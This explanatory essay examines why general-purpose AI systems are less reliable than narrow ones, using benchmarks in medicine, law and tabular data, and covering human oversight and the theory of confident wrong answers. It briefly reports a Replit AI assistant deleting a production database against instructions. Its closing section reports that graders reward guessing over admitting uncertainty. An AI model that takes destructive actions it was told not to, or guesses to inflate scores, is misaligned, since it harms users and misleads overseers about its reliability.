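# Why general-purpose AI systems are less reliable than narrow ones, and what human supervision can and cannot compensate for

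## Narrow systems, general-purpose systems and what it means to rely on one

Developers build and test a narrow AI system for a single defined task, and its output comes from a limited set, such as match or no match for two photographs of a face, a score for the risk of reoffending, or one of five departments for an incoming letter. A general-purpose model learns from broad data, and people can direct it in ordinary language to attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Most people use such a model as part of a general-purpose system, which also includes the interface, tools and standing instructions around the model. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system that runs on GPT models. An agent is a general-purpose system that carries out a task in many steps and can act through tools, for example by editing files or making purchases on a website.

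The line between narrow and general-purpose systems is less sharp than the names suggest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. They do so because researchers can adapt models of that type to many tasks, although AlphaFold 3 itself only predicts the structures of biological molecules. A product that does one job can also be built on a general-purpose model. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, treat any such product as general-purpose, arguing that it keeps the model's properties.

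### How developers make each kind

A local council that receives a thousand letters a week might want software to send each one to the right department. To build a narrow system for this, the developers first fix the list of possible answers, say five departments. Clerks then label several thousand old letters with the correct one. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the loss function, a formula that measures the gap between the model's answers and the clerks' answers. The developers then test the finished system on labelled letters they kept out of training. If it misroutes 100 letters out of 1,000, its measured error rate is 10%, a figure that holds for letters like the ones in the test. Because every letter has a label, the developers can also see which departments, types of letter and senders the mistakes involve.

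Developers build a general-purpose model without knowing about the council. They gather a huge amount of material from across the internet and, in pre-training, adjust the weights until the model predicts that material well. With text, this means predicting what comes next. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and program code, where correctness is easier to verify, they reward correct results directly.

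The council becomes involved only after all this. A clerk writes a prompt describing the five departments, and the system is routing letters the same afternoon. The clerk can also ask it to summarise a letter, draft a reply, or judge whether the writer is in danger. Each new use takes about as much work as writing the instruction for it, and the process doesn't require anyone to label any letters. The answers will read well even if nobody does. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its *Preliminary Report* for the United Nations, notes that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text and that users often take confident wording as a sign of accuracy.

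### Output with no agreed standard of correctness

Relins and Birks, of the University of Leeds, base their argument on this difference in how the systems are built. Their position paper is about policing and reports no experiment of its own.

Developers must specify a narrow tool's task to train it, and that specification defines a correct output. They can therefore measure the tool's error rate with little extra work and break it down by ethnicity or age to look for bias. A study of one face-matching system also bears on the next, since the task stays the same. And because narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, there are few enough of them for auditors and regulators to keep up.

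A general-purpose model removes the need for that work. In a police force, it would typically produce prose, such as a summary of a witness statement or an assessment of a report that a child may be at risk. A summary can be worded correctly in many ways, but one made up entirely of true sentences can still leave out the one fact that mattered. As Relins and Birks write, "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". Counting the errors in such texts requires deciding what an error is, and for most of this work no agreed standard exists. Relins and Birks also cite programming, where checking looks easy. When Rein tested models on programming tasks in 2025, code that passed the automatic tests was frequently still unfit for use.

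Relins and Birks concede that narrow tools also have a poor record in criminal justice, including in facial recognition and predicting reoffending. They claim only that these tools' weaknesses are known to some degree, because the tools produced outputs that outsiders could count.

The argument is convincing for open-ended prose but much weaker when a general-purpose model has to choose one of five departments. The council can label 1,000 old letters and score the model on them just as it would score a narrow system, although it no longer has to. Relins and Birks would reply that the result describes one version of the model, which the supplier may change. That is true, but AI systems of every kind need retesting after changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask for a new test of the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes,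 since the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. The problem therefore comes partly from the technology, when the output is free text, and partly from buyers who skip tests they could have run.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Reliability is how consistent and predictable its successes and failures are, and how limited the harm from its failures is.

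The second idea, reliability, comes from engineering. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, cite the definition in international standards, which is the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. They then describe how the required functions grow from one kind of system to the next. A conventional AI system has to classify or predict consistently. One that generates text has to be factual, safe and appropriate to the context, and an agent has to plan and act safely among people and other agents in surroundings that nobody has fully described. Pan and colleagues conclude that a claim of reliability means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The useful product of such work is an operating range, the set of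 cases in which testing has shown that errors are rare enough for the purpose. For a letter sorter, the range might be typed letters in English.

Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. Suppose a council tests two letter sorters, and each gets 900 letters out of 1,000 right. Sorter A fails only on the 100 handwritten letters, while Sorter B's 100 failures are spread across letters of every kind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual tests of agents because accuracy cannot distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure at the same rate. With Sorter A, clerks can take over the 100 handwritten letters and, if they make no mistakes, remove every error. If they instead check a random 100 of Sorter B's letters, they will find about 10 errors and miss about 90. To catch them all, they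 would have to read all 1,000 letters, which would leave little reason to use the sorter.

Four terms describe the properties that separate systems like these.

- Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions end the same way, so that a system which fails a task every time is consistent on that task.
- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success: of the answers to which a system attaches 80% confidence, 80% should be right.
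- Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones.
- Abstention is declining to answer, or stating that the answer is not known.

Calibration without discrimination doesn't help a reviewer much. If Sorter B attached 90% confidence to every letter, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the clerks would not know which letters to open. If it gave low scores mostly to the letters it got wrong, the clerks could start with those, and its scattered errors would become nearly as manageable as Sorter A's. Abstention is a cruder way to direct reviewers, since the system hands doubtful cases to a person. Pan and colleagues count abstention as a success when the system lacks support for an answer, though someone then has to do the work.

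A success rate doesn't measure how much harm errors do, because it counts a badly formatted date the same as a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence up to late 2025, describe the performance of general-purpose systems as "jagged", or uneven. The systems could answer graduate-level science questions but miscounted the objects in a picture. They sometimes gave different outputs to identical inputs. Adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem could lower their accuracy considerably, and some answers cited sources that do not exist (known as fabrication or hallucination). In one study cited in the review, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia.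 A person who can solve a hard problem can nearly always solve an easy one, and users assume the same of these systems without noticing. That assumption is wrong, which is a large part of why the errors are difficult to anticipate.

Small mishaps, sometimes just a pop-up advertisement, could also derail agents on long tasks. The best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but they reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, roughly a fifth as long. The review estimated that these lengths were doubling roughly every seven months, so they are now out of date and the ratio between them is more informative. Bengio and colleagues also report that systems generally became more reliable during 2025 and fabricated less often, but they found no combination of methods that ensures the reliability critical uses require.

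### Forms of human supervision

Human supervision, or human oversight, means people checking, correcting, approving or stopping what an AI system does. The term covers at least three quite different arrangements.

In the most familiar form of human supervision, a person approves each output before anybody acts on it. Relins and Birks criticise this form, though they argue that it works with a narrow tool because the person and the machine do different things. The tool supplies a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds context the tool lacked and makes the decision. When a general-purpose system writes the whole analysis, the officer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out afresh, and then the system has saved no labour. They call the combination of full productivity gains and meaningful review incoherent.

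That seems too strong as a general rule, because checking often takes less work than producing. Looking up whether a cited court case exists takes a minute or two, however long the brief. The claim does hold for omissions, because somebody has to read a 200-page file to learn what a two-page summary of it left out.

In another arrangement, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. This suits agents, which take too many small actions for anyone to approve each one. The person needs a visible sign that something is going wrong and enough time to react. A log entry showing that an agent has deleted a database, for example, comes too late to prevent the deletion. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents leave people fewer chances to intervene.

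People can also review results in bulk afterwards by drawing samples, counting errors and reading complaints. This comes too late to keep an individual letter from going to the wrong department, but it can reveal that the sorter misroutes nearly every letter written in Polish, which a clerk who approves letters one by one may never notice.

An organisation that promises "human oversight" may mean any of these, at any strength. The United Nations panel says in its *Preliminary Report* that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement. The panel also insists that evaluators judge the deployed system, with its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone, which would mean including the clerks in the test.

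### Two claims inside "less reliable"

Saying that general-purpose systems are less reliable than narrow ones can mean that they make more errors on the same task or that their errors are harder to predict. People conflate these two claims, but the kind of evidence for each is different.

A trial could test whether a general-purpose system makes more errors than a narrow one by running both on the same labelled cases and counting the errors. The answer may differ from task to task and may change with the next model. Relins and Birks do not compare error rates, so their paper does not settle this question. It does support the claim about foreseeing errors, which is that the buyer of a general-purpose system often has no tested range of cases to rely on and, for free text, no agreed way of establishing one. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. Bengio and colleagues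 report that AI systems have diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians in specific simulated settings, but that the same systems lack the consistency that real clinics need.

Whether the number of errors or their predictability matters more depends on what the people around the system can do. Suppose the council replaces Sorter B with a better general-purpose system that misroutes only 30 letters in 1,000, still scattered unpredictably, while Sorter A still misroutes all 100 handwritten ones. If no clerks are available, the general-purpose system is the better choice, with 30 errors against 100. If clerks can handle 100 letters, they can sort all the handwritten ones and leave Sorter A with no errors, whereas checking 100 random letters from the general-purpose system would catch about three errors and leave 27. Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation and nuclear engineering the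 principle that engineers should prefer failures they can foresee, even to rarer ones that they can't. In the council's post room, this holds only if someone takes the handwritten letters out of the pile.

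## Choosing between a narrow and a general-purpose system for the same job

Since 2025, researchers have compared specialised and general-purpose systems on the same X-rays, hospital records, patient messages and legal questions, and neither kind has been consistently better. The results depend largely on what "specialised" means. CheXbert is a narrow system that labels radiologists' reports with findings from a fixed list. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions, is a language model trained on medical literature, and it can write open-ended prose like any other. General-purpose models have lost more often to systems trained on the exact task than to models trained broadly on medicine.

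### Medical images and medical text

The gap between general-purpose and narrow models can be very wide for images. *CheXthought* (2026) compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small general-purpose model that accepts images, with models trained on chest X-ray material, using chest X-rays from two public collections. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking got 76.3% of the normal X-rays right, the most of any model, but only 4.3% of the abnormal ones, the fewest. Its overall accuracy was 40.3%, which implies that about half of the X-rays were normal and that labeling every one normal would have scored about 50%.

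Larger models do better, though the evidence on them is less direct. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, report that GPT-5 answered 52% to 64% of questions about mammograms correctly, depending on the dataset, while specialised systems exceed 80%. They ran only GPT models, so the figure for specialised systems comes from different cases. GPT-5 also averaged 95% on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, so a hospital that judged it by that score would badly overestimate how well it reads mammograms.

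General-purpose models have also outperformed narrow ones on images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* compared seven models on the same radiology cases, with 360 diagnoses from each. All seven were too inaccurate to use, but Gemini 2.0 was right 29.2% of the time and ChatGPT-4o 23.3%, against 10.6% for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of the general-purpose model LLaVA. LLaVA itself scored 8.1%, so its medical training added at most 2.5 points, much less than the lead of the bigger general-purpose models.

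Medical training helps more when the underlying model is recent. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, beat much larger general-purpose models on medical images. Those models took up to 500 times as much computation to run as the smallest MedGemma. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, a larger MedGemma often came second on questions about HIV care, but the other medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. The researchers warn that the models also differed in age, size and design, so the result does not show that medical training is useless.

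Sorting text into fixed categories is the task most like handling the council's letters, and the gap between narrow and general-purpose systems is smaller there. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) compares CheXbert with Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model that received one worked example and no training for the task. Qwen scored 82.4 against CheXbert's 80.1 on one set of reports and 81.4 against 82.6 on another. The researchers also trained a much smaller language model on the task, and it beat CheXbert by two points on the second set, although CheXbert did better on reports that resembled the training data.

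A small model trained on a hospital's own labelled cases can outperform a much larger one that lacks that training. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, researchers trained MacBERT, a language model with 0.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on a hospital's data to sort patients' online requests. It outperformed Qwen2.5-7B, which is 70 times as large, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model, neither of which had been given any of that data. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, but a buyer who can either write a prompt or pay for a training project faces the same unequal comparison. They add that large language models sometimes invent categories that are not on the list.

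*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a heated comparison involving products that doctors use every day. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone tested three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and two specialized medical products (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI) on 500 questions from two public benchmarks. The general-purpose models did better. Peer reviewers objected that the benchmark answers had been in those models' training data, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and the general-purpose models again did better.

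OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample and that nobody else could reproduce it. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi found the physicians' questions the most convincing part, but noted that this kind of ranking favours fluent, conversational answers. A later study put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped develop the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers. None of this work measured what happened to patients.

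### Structured data

Hospitals and banks keep much of their information in tables, with a row for each patient or loan and columns for age, blood pressure or income. The usual way to build a narrow predictor from such a table is XGBoost, which fits a long series of decision trees to the labelled rows, each tree correcting the errors of those before it. TabPFN was pre-trained once, and a user gives it labelled rows along with the new ones and gets predictions with no further training. It is general only across tables, but it still tests whether one ready-made model can replace many purpose-built ones.

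A general-purpose system can, on average, outperform a narrow one at the same job. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tabular data, with XGBoost, which is trained separately for each dataset. Over ten runs on each of 49 datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the difference was larger than the margin of error. TabPFN also scored higher under each of eight kinds of tampering with the data, though in one case the lead could have been due to chance.

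An average over 49 tables does not reliably predict the result on any one of them. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives results for eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 did better on diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but its lead of 0.016 on heart disease was less than half the spread between repeated runs. XGBoost did better on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU, and both leads were much larger than the spread. The two models practically tied on the other three datasets. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) also found no pre-trained model that consistently beat XGBoost on eICU. The researchers suggest that differences between the hospitals in eICU may be part of the reason.

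Language models have a worse record than older methods on tables. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites two earlier comparisons on clinical data, one of them on predicting deaths from COVID-19, and the older methods performed better in both. A chatbot therefore needs more evidence in its favor than the other candidates when the job consists of working with rows and columns.

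### A narrow system in the hands of radiologists

These comparisons leave out the people who would use the systems. The best evidence on a narrow system working with people comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), reports the trial's final results.

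Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, a narrow system called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist then read every examination, and a second also read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the system to help detect cancers.

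Screening with the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more does not prove that the screening was better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the system and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the system met that criterion, but the trial does not prove that it reduces their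 number.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with the system and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so using the system did not increase false alarms.

This evidence covers version 1.7 of Transpara under one reading rule. When researchers compared that version with version 2.1 on past screenings, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. Under the Swedish rule, the upgrade would send more of the cancers that screening already detects to a second radiologist but do little about those it misses. A trial on this scale was feasible because the task and output format stayed the same over 20 months and 100,000 women, which is seldom true of the work people give to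 a chatbot.

### How narrow systems fail

BoneView, a commercial fracture detector, shows how far a narrow system's performance can fall when the cases change. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* reports that, in a set of 998 emergency radiographs, BoneView flagged 89% of those with a fracture or dislocation. *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* tested it on 16 children with inflicted fractures, whose median age was 2.4 months, and it found 46% of the fractures. The second test was small, and the two counted detections slightly differently, but those limitations are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

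The drop was also foreseeable. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* describes BoneView as meant for patients aged two and over. An operating range like this lets a hospital avoid the problem entirely, but only if somebody there enforces the age limit.

Some narrow systems have failed on the cases they were built for. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a system that predicted patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic had supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Epic had reported results between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The system missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic later revised the predictor and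 advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. The predictor had one task and an output that anyone could count, as Relins and Birks would want, yet it was widely used before outsiders published these results.

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find positions that KataGo mishandles, and by 2023 it was winning more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. It drew KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. Further training taught KataGo to resist the original attack, but in 2024 some of the same researchers found new attacks that beat the strengthened versions. Testing against ordinary opponents would not have exposed the weakness, because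 they do not play that way. This matters for any system that faces people with a reason to fool it, such as a fraud detector.

Self-driving cars do one job and have had years of testing at it. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights on. The company's remote operators could help stuck cars one at a time, but they appear to have been overwhelmed when so many stopped at once, and Waymo suspended the service for the day. Human supervision planned around an average rate of failure can break down when one cause sets off many failures together.

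### Specialised products built on general-purpose models

Independent researchers have tested specialised products built on general-purpose models most thoroughly in legal research. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents that seem relevant to the question and passes them, with the question, to a language model that writes the answer. A model on its own may guess a plausible year when asked when a court decided an obscure case, but with retrieval it can copy the year from the case record. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said in 2024 that the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

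Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim in spring 2024 with 202 legal questions registered in advance. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. This definition is broader than fabrication, since the cited source may well exist. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. GPT-4, given no documents, hallucinated in 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

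Retrieval had removed many of the fabrications, but Westlaw's tool still quoted a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe, the tools misread a real document. They reported the opposite of what a court had decided, mistook one side's argument for the court's ruling, or relied on a precedent that the Supreme Court had since overturned. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of a judge who never existed, it offered a real opinion by another judge.

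Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer must read and understand the source to notice them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) likewise found that both companies' tools gave answers that sounded reasonable but often cited cases that did not support them. Retrieval therefore reduces errors but makes many of those that remain slower to check.

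A third product in the test, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but it answered 62% of the questions incompletely or not at all. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. A system can have a low error rate because it seldom answers, so a buyer also needs to know how often it does.

Those results are from 2024, and the models inside such products have changed since, but newer tests still find plenty of errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two companies' tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Both expensive specialised products did worse than an ordinary retrieval system built on a general-purpose model, which had scored 66% in earlier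 work.

They also failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI, which accepts questions of no more than 300 characters, gave 596 false positives, reporting laws that did not exist in many states. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that existed. Its answers were also unstable, and 12 of 24 changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

The best result, 83%, came from STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build. It also uses a language model, but it first divides the statutes by their structure and attaches to each provision the definitions and cross-references it depends on. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real laws that government attorneys had missed when they spent six months compiling the official list. Correcting the list raises STARA's accuracy to 92%, but 83% is the fairer figure for comparison because the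 researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools. In a partial check, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were correct.

A buyer can learn rather little about a product's errors from knowing which model it contains, because the search method also matters. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search methods with four language models and tested the resulting systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a civil code in French. GPT-5 with a keyword search did best overall, but about 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code contained at least one statement that the evidence contradicted or did not support. When GPT-5 was combined with a search method that matches meaning instead of keywords, those figures were 36% and 22%.

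Long answers were more likely to contain a fault. Only 1.5% of the individual statements in the best system's data protection answers were faulty, but an average answer contained about 18 statements, so one answer in five had at least one fault, which matters to a lawyer who needs the whole answer to be right.

### What favours each choice

Labelled cases from the job itself matter most in this choice. Developers can use them to train a narrow system, as they did with the hospital's data for MacBERT, and buyers can use them to test a finished product before relying on it. A council without labelled cases can start with a general-purpose system and have clerks record the correct department for every letter they check. After a few months, the council will have the cases it needs to compare the alternatives.

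The next consideration is the set of possible outputs. A narrow system that sorts items into five departments cannot output a sixth, but nobody can build a narrow system to draft replies or summarise a file. For those tasks, the choice is between a general-purpose system, with or without retrieval, and a person.

A fixed list of outputs also has no place for cases its developers did not anticipate. A tenant's letter about a broken boiler may mention, in its last line, that the writer no longer wants to live. A narrow sorter, however accurate, can only send the letter to Housing because it has no other suitable output. A general-purpose system might flag it if it is instructed to look for signs of danger. Where unusual cases matter most and nobody can list them in advance, this breadth is a good reason to accept less predictable errors, provided that somebody still checks a sample of the letters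 the system did not flag.

Whether a narrow system is worth building depends on how many cases it will handle and how serious its errors are. Suppose a council's clerks spend a minute labelling each of 5,000 old letters to train a narrow sorter, about 83 hours in all, and the sorter then misroutes 20 fewer letters per thousand than a general-purpose system. If each misrouted letter takes 15 minutes to correct, a council with 1,000 letters a week saves five hours a week and recovers the labelling time in about four months. A council with 50 letters a week saves 15 minutes a week and needs more than six years. If a misrouted letter can lead to someone losing their home, even the small council has reason to build the narrow sorter.

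The payback also depends on the task staying the same. If the council merges two departments every year, the developers of a narrow system have to relabel the data and retrain the system each time, whereas a clerk using a general-purpose system can rewrite the prompt in a few minutes. Either system then has to be tested again. A buyer avoids most of the development cost if somebody else has already built a narrow system and tried it on similar cases, as with Transpara in Sweden, but still has to check that its own cases resemble those in the trial.

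Buyers can also combine the two. The small models in *ChestPheNoT* were general-purpose language models that were trained further to label X-ray reports, and a hospital can run them on its own computers. A council could likewise train a small model on its 5,000 labelled letters and keep a large general-purpose system for the letters that fit none of the five departments.

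## Why a general-purpose model gives confident wrong answers

A council that uses a general-purpose system for its unusual letters will sometimes get a fluent, specific and false answer from it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

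Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace confident wrong answers to two stages of training. Pre-training produces a model that makes these errors even if all its training text is true. Post-training could remove many of them, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### How true text can produce a model that writes falsehoods

A writer who never gets a date wrong must be able to tell wrong dates from right ones. In that sense, producing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality by using a language model as a classifier.

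They start with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and write |V| and |E| for the number of each. They then construct a test. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors drawn at random. The model accepts an item if it assigns that item a probability greater than 1/|E|. The result is:

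error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it wrongly accepts or rejects. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of accepted items in the model's output and their share in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a text. If it accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test, so the mistake weighs at least twice as much in the model's output. If the model rejects a true text, it has given that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must still give its low-probability texts the right total probability. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

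A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text shows how tight the bound can be. Nothing in the text favors any of the 365 dates, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets exactly half of the test wrong. The inequality then implies an error rate of at least 363/364 when it generates a date, and the actual rate is 364/365.

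Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, which is what training is designed to do. The argument applies to any model that developers fit closely to a body of text, regardless of its neural network design or whether it predicts one word at a time.

Calibration, usually a virtue, leads to errors here because the inequality compares the model's output with its training text, not its stated confidence with its success rate. People rarely publish a sentence saying they don't know somebody's birthday, so a model that imitates published text will rarely produce one either. A model that abstained whenever it lacked the fact would depart from that text, which would raise δ.

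### Facts that appear only once

The inequality is most useful for arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from patterns in the data. A model can learn spelling rules from other words, but one person's birthday gives no clue to another's.

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of training examples whose subject is mentioned only once. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text concern people who come up only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention will concern somebody new. A base model, which has had only pre-training, will answer questions about these new people as readily as people do in its training text, and nearly all of its answers will be wrong.

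The number of facts that appear only once in the text therefore indicates roughly how many never appear. The model may have memorised every fact that appears once, and its unavoidable errors are about people the text never mentions.

The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from that 20%. If the collection holds 100 million mentions of birthdays and the model is perfectly calibrated in the sense above, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With only one million mentions, it falls to about 8%, because chance plays a larger part in a smaller sample. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the limit, so the estimate is not overly pessimistic for such a model. Later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely supported the relationship.

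*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) lists obituaries and town meeting notes as places where facts appear only once. A council's business consists largely of such facts. The capital of France appears in the training text many thousands of times, but the date a committee approved a particular loft conversion may appear once or not at all.

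A model can still make errors when the minimum error rate is zero. Books and articles leave traces in many places, such as publishers' pages and other authors' references, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. Poor representation also explains why DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three each time. The model receives the word in chunks, roughly D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out first and got the right answer, one, which would not have required more training text.

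The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so it leaves out the errors they add. It also uses a limited definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, on which the theorem builds, a fact is whatever the source of the documents contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 inequality allows any division of texts into valid ones and errors, provided all the training text is valid, but someone still has to make that division.

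### How grading rewards guessing

The theorem about one-off facts describes base models, which people rarely use directly. Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores zero, while a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. However unsure a model is, it can get a higher expected score by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

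A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence threshold t, below which the model should abstain, and scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and minus t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. If t is 0, there is no penalty, and answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6, compared with 0 for abstaining.

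Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including ones for science questions, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than the later GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but it answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini a score of −5.

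When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Instructions can therefore greatly change how often the same model guesses, and a buyer who looks only at accuracy would prefer the setting that produces more errors.

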